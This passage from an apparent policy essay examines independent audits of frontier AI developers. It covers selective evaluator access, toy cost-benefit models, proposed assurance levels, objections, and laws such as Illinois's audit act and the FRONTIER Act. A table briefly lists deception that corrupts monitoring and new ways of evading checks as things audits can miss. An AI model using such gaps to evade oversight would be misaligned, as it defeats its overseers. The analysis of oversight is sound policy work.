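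All this evidence comes from developers that allowed some access. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private reports only because Anthropic supplied both. Academics need less cooperation to test a model that is already on sale, but they can't see the developer's internal models or logs.

Developers can also withdraw access. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute had recently publicised what Mythos 5 did in its tests, but the timing alone doesn't show retaliation, and there may be other reasons for the change.

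Selective access can make developers look more accurate than they are. Suppose 50 of 100 safety claims are accurate, and developers let outsiders check 40 of the accurate claims but only 10 of the inaccurate ones. Outsiders would then confirm 80% of the claims they checked, but only 20% of the unchecked claims would be accurate.

Other selection effects may instead make faults look more common than they are. Evaluators may concentrate on the models that worry them most, and a study that finds a fault is probably easier to publish than one that finds nothing. We therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how often developers' claims are true, and they are even weaker evidence about companies that give outside evaluators no access.

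In four reviews over about a year, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low or very low. This repeated agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviews were independent of one another. METR made all four judgements, mostly from material Anthropic had provided, so a blind spot in METR's methods or in Anthropic's records could affect them all.

A developer could also use a veto to hide a review altogether. Anthropic didn't use its veto over the October review, but if it had blocked an earlier review by another evaluator, the public might never have known. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that under newer terms, six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can redact certain categories of information but not block publication. Anthropic is arranging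 three levels of access for other evaluators, some of whom will still need its permission to publish.

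## Which AI safety claims need a right of audit

Outsiders can check some safety claims without the developer's permission, so an audit right would add little for those. To check others, they need the developer to give them access to the company's records. For four kinds of claim, the table shows which facts outsiders can check without that access and which they can't.

| | Test results that outsiders can reproduce | Internal facts: security, internal use of models, incident logs | Judgements of overall risk | Promises |
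|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | Enough for faults that customers notice | Not enough when the harm falls on others | Weak, because interests differ most over large disasters | Weak once keeping the promise becomes expensive |
| Proof | Enough, if the model is on sale and the method is public | Possible, but outsiders don't know which records exist | Impossible | Impossible in advance |
| Penalties | Useful, because false claims are easy to expose | Weak, because false claims are hard to expose | Weak, because the law excuses reasonable opinions | Useful only if the promise is legally binding |
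| Reputation | Strong | Weak, unless somebody leaks | Weak, because disasters are rare | Strong only if the promise is specific |
| Rivals and insiders | Enough, because rivals can rerun the tests | Rivals can't see the records, and employees may be afraid to talk | Rivals may be equally optimistic | They can point out a broken promise |
| What an audit right adds | A little | A great deal | The evidence behind the judgement, and a second opinion | Evidence of whether the developer is keeping it |

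Claims about test results differ from claims about internal facts mainly in how likely a lie is to be exposed. In the earlier reputation example, a developer's future credibility was worth 9. A 90% chance of exposure would deter lies worth up to 8.1, but a 2% chance would deter only those worth up to 0.18. An audit that was certain to happen and exposed half of all false claims would raise that 0.18 to 4.5.

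Even when anyone can rerun a test, the result may not apply to the product people use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit can be right about the model it examined but wrong about the company. A developer runs many versions of its models, and outsiders may have tested the version that behaves best. The developer may also loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. An auditor with inside access can confirm that the tested version is the one people use.

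A right of audit is most useful for claims about what happens inside a company. A company's most capable model may run only on its own computers, where no customer or academic can test it. Auditors could check how the company has used its computing power, which might reveal a large undisclosed training run. They could also compare its incident logs with its public statements.

An auditor can find out what a "low" overall risk rating depends on, even though she can't measure whether the risk is low. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse when one of them stops being true. METR accepted Anthropic's "low" rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, so under this rule METR's agreement would lapse when Anthropic built a much more capable model. The auditor would still have to use her judgement, but readers would know when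 to stop relying on it.

Promises need more than an audit. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them. Only some said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Declining to comment doesn't show that a company dropped its commitments. An auditor could have found out whether it had, but it would take a contract or a law to stop the company from dropping them.

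### What an audit is worth

Suppose 10% of models are dangerous. Each release benefits the public by 5, and releasing a dangerous model also causes harm of 100. An unaudited release is then worth 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5 on average. A regulator who can't tell which models are dangerous should block them all if she has the power.

Now suppose an audit catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Out of every 100 models, 81 safe ones and 2 dangerous ones pass. Releasing these 83 brings a benefit of 415 and causes harm of 200, so the average net benefit is 2.15 per model audited, before the cost of the audit.

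| Policy | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Average value per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 90 | 10 | −5 |
| Block everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release what passes an audit that catches 80% | 81 | 2 | 2.15 |
| Release what passes an audit that catches 50% | 81 | 5 | −0.70 |

The better audit is therefore worth 2.15 per model to a regulator who would otherwise block everything, and 7.15 if the models would otherwise all go on sale.

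Whether a developer would invite this audit depends on what happens if it refuses. Suppose the developer receives 2 of the 5 in benefits, pays 0.3 for the audit and bears none of the harm. Like the regulator, it doesn't know whether its model is dangerous.

If the regulator blocks every unaudited model, the developer earns nothing without an audit. With an audit, it has an 83% chance of releasing the model and earns 0.83 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.36 on average, so it invites the auditor. If nobody can block the release, the developer earns 2 by refusing the audit and an average of 1.36 by accepting it and withholding any model that fails. It therefore refuses, although the audit would be worth far more to the public than it costs.

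The developer would invite the audit if it bore more than 8% of the harm, because the audit lowers the expected harm from 10 to 2. It would also invite the audit if it expected to lose more than 32% of its sales by refusing.

A power to block releases can therefore achieve much of what an audit right would when a company wants to sell its model. It doesn't help with a model the company uses only internally, because there is no release to block. The regulator would also have to stop the developer from shopping for a lenient auditor.

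### The case for deep and compulsory audits

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't solve the problem, because many important details should stay confidential and need experts to interpret them. A company's own safety teams also come under pressure to approve releases on schedule. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of relying on internal checks, since Boeing had done much of the airliner's safety certification itself.

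Brundage and colleagues' best argument for compulsory audits is that if only careful developers agree to them, those developers bear the expense while careless rivals make the same claims for less. The public also remains exposed to the developers with the worst practices. To speed up adoption, Brundage and colleagues recommend clearer insurance cover for AI risks and audit requirements in government purchasing. But a careless developer could do without government customers, so their argument seems to support a legal duty to be audited as well.

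Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain work or influence from more auditing. As with anyone who has a stake in the outcome, their arguments deserve more weight than their endorsement.

The proposal sets out four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
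|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions and some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; internal records, test logs and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
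| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large hidden training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; surprise inspections and checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

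Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first audits at level 1. In January 2026, they thought level 3 would be very difficult and level 4 wasn't yet feasible, though both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

The levels they recommend for now would therefore catch mistakes and carelessness more reliably than lies. Some important failures are honest mistakes, such as the gap in Anthropic's filters that went unnoticed for eleven months. But a level 1 auditor largely accepts what the company says, so a regulator who wants to deter deliberate deception needs deeper audits.

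### Objections to mandatory audits

Audits carry a risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and they acknowledge that an auditor with several clients could carry ideas from one to another. Companies negotiating a merger face similar risks, so they often let a "clean team" read the confidential files and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

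AI auditors could likewise work at the developer's offices on monitored computers. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried running tests inside secure hardware, which protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. So far they have tried this only on small systems that aren't in commercial use. These precautions reduce the risk but can't remove it.

Smaller companies worry most about the cost of audits. Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI startups, called the audits in an Illinois bill an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). But the bill covered only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of revenue.

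Delay can cost much more than the fee. In the earlier example, releasing a model a week early added $13 million to the profit of a company the size of Anthropic. Waiting for an evaluation that takes 20 working days would delay the release by four weeks and cost about $52 million. Auditors can avoid much of this delay by following a model through its training, so that they have little left to do when the model is finished.

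Making the developer pay for the audit can even help screen out dangerous models. In the example above, a developer that knows its model is dangerous has a 20% chance of passing, so it expects to earn 0.4 from an audit, while one that knows its model is safe expects to earn 1.8. A fee between these amounts would discourage only the developer with the dangerous model from applying.

A shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, compares it to a city where only three firms can inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works like a ban. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, said that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial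 intelligence accountability bill*. That may be true of checking whether a company followed its own procedures, but far fewer people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Legislators would therefore do well to require audits of a few developers first and include others as more auditors qualify.

Developers may also capture their auditors, as happened in Gujarat before the reform. In other fields, an auditor's independence is considered doubtful under the rules if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's income. AI auditors may struggle to meet this standard because there are few frontier developers. A firm with six clients paying equal fees would get 17% of its income from each. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would help more than limiting how much of their income can come from one client.

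Some officials in the Trump administration suspect auditors of the opposite bias. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Such a bias could make auditors too strict, which would make audits less useful. If the auditor in the example failed half of all safe models instead of a tenth, the value of the audit would fall from 2.15 to 0.35. A regulator could guard against this by recording how often each auditor fails models that others pass, and by letting developers correct factual errors before publication.

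An audit can also do harm by making people too confident. If it catches only half of dangerous models, a model that passes still has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 5% limit for a worthwhile release. A regulator who allows every passing model to be released gets −0.70 per model, which is worse than blocking everything. But if the models would go on sale anyway, even this weak audit improves the result from −5 to −0.70. The danger is therefore greatest when a weak audit replaces a stricter rule. Reports should state the level of assurance and what the auditor couldn't rule out, so that readers don't take a pass for a guarantee.

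David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience", Eastland reports. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, made a milder objection in Illinois, arguing that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection is strong for judgements of catastrophic risk, where even the evaluators admit that their methods are weak.

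The objection that the science of AI is too immature for audits is much weaker for facts internal to a company. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI to find out whether a company kept its logs, followed its own release procedure or left out bad test results. Auditors often already know how to check the claims for which an audit right adds most.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argues that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This is plausible for faults that would drive customers away. But in the example, market pressure alone would be enough only if refusing an audit reduced sales by almost a third. Customers may not punish a developer that heavily over a remote danger to other people, especially if its unaudited model is cheaper or better.

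Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, argues that audits may not be enough. Outside testers can spot faults but "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves, she says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). She wants common measurement standards, a duty to fix the faults auditors find, and clear rules about who is responsible. The Gujarat experiment supports her view, because the factories that improved were mostly those facing harsh penalties for a bad result.

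### From invited audits to audit rights

Current and proposed arrangements differ in whether a developer can refuse an audit and what happens if it fails one.

| Arrangement | Can a developer refuse? | Who chooses the auditor? | Can a failed audit stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes | The developer | No |
| Industry standards body (proposed) | Yes at first, but perhaps not later | The body runs the review | Not at first, but perhaps later |
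| EU Code of Practice | Yes, by not signing | The developer | Not automatically |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | No | The developer | No |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | No | The largest developers, from a licensed group | Not automatically |

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is closest to an invited audit. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no penalties, names no supervising agency and doesn't specify what auditors must test, according to *Trump's AI Accord* in National Law Review. The accord describes four layers of control: a company's own safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

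On 3 December, the White House announced the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for the board committees to meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

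The dates make the promise easier to check, because in January anyone will be able to ask whether a company has named its auditor. But the pledge sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The January deadline may also change little at OpenAI, which already presents its November agreements with evaluators as meeting the pledge.

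In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. Industry would mostly fund it. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States, according to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*.

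That second stage would let the body block a release, and in the example that power makes developers willing to accept an audit. Thirty days would also leave time for a proper evaluation, unlike the four working days that SecureBio had with Astra. But pre-release reviews wouldn't cover models that companies only use internally, and a body that depends on industry money could become lenient.

OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies don't appear to have launched it yet. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis, who became chair of Google DeepMind in August, has continued to call for international standards.

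The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from blocking releases, but it also gives developers a reason not to search very hard. A developer can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025. The Act itself is closer to an audit right, because it lets the European Commission evaluate a model, appoint experts to help and fine a developer that refuses access.

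The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first American state law to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents that the company published only in redacted form. The developer may limit note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

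The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's main safety section. Like California's law, that section bans false statements, so she should look for false claims as well as missing paperwork. If her audit exposes half of the false claims and the attorney general always wins the maximum first fine of $1 million, the law would deter lies worth up to $500,000 to the company. That is four times the figure in the earlier example of a fine without audits, but still tiny compared with what the company could gain from an early release.

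The law also leaves the developer with a lot of control:

- The developer chooses and pays the auditor.
- The law promises access to materials but doesn't mention interviews with staff.
- Several models could go on sale between one annual audit and the next.
- The developer redacts the report before publishing it, and the copies it must give the state are redacted too.

Illinois auditors mostly check whether a company follows a safety framework it wrote itself, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require licensed organisations to judge whether developers' frameworks keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when a company uses its models internally. Amuse on X explains that this requirement would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending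 on AI development over three years. Other large developers would face annual compliance audits, much as in Illinois.

The Commerce Department would license the auditors. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that the power to revoke a licence would keep auditors careful while leaving them free to improve their methods. It also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, thinks private audits are not enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

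OpenAI supports the bill, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. Their support goes against their interest in avoiding inspection, but established companies can gain from rules that newer rivals find hard to meet. They may also prefer one national law to many state laws. In mid-September the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of its sponsors says it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, so if Congress passes it before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.
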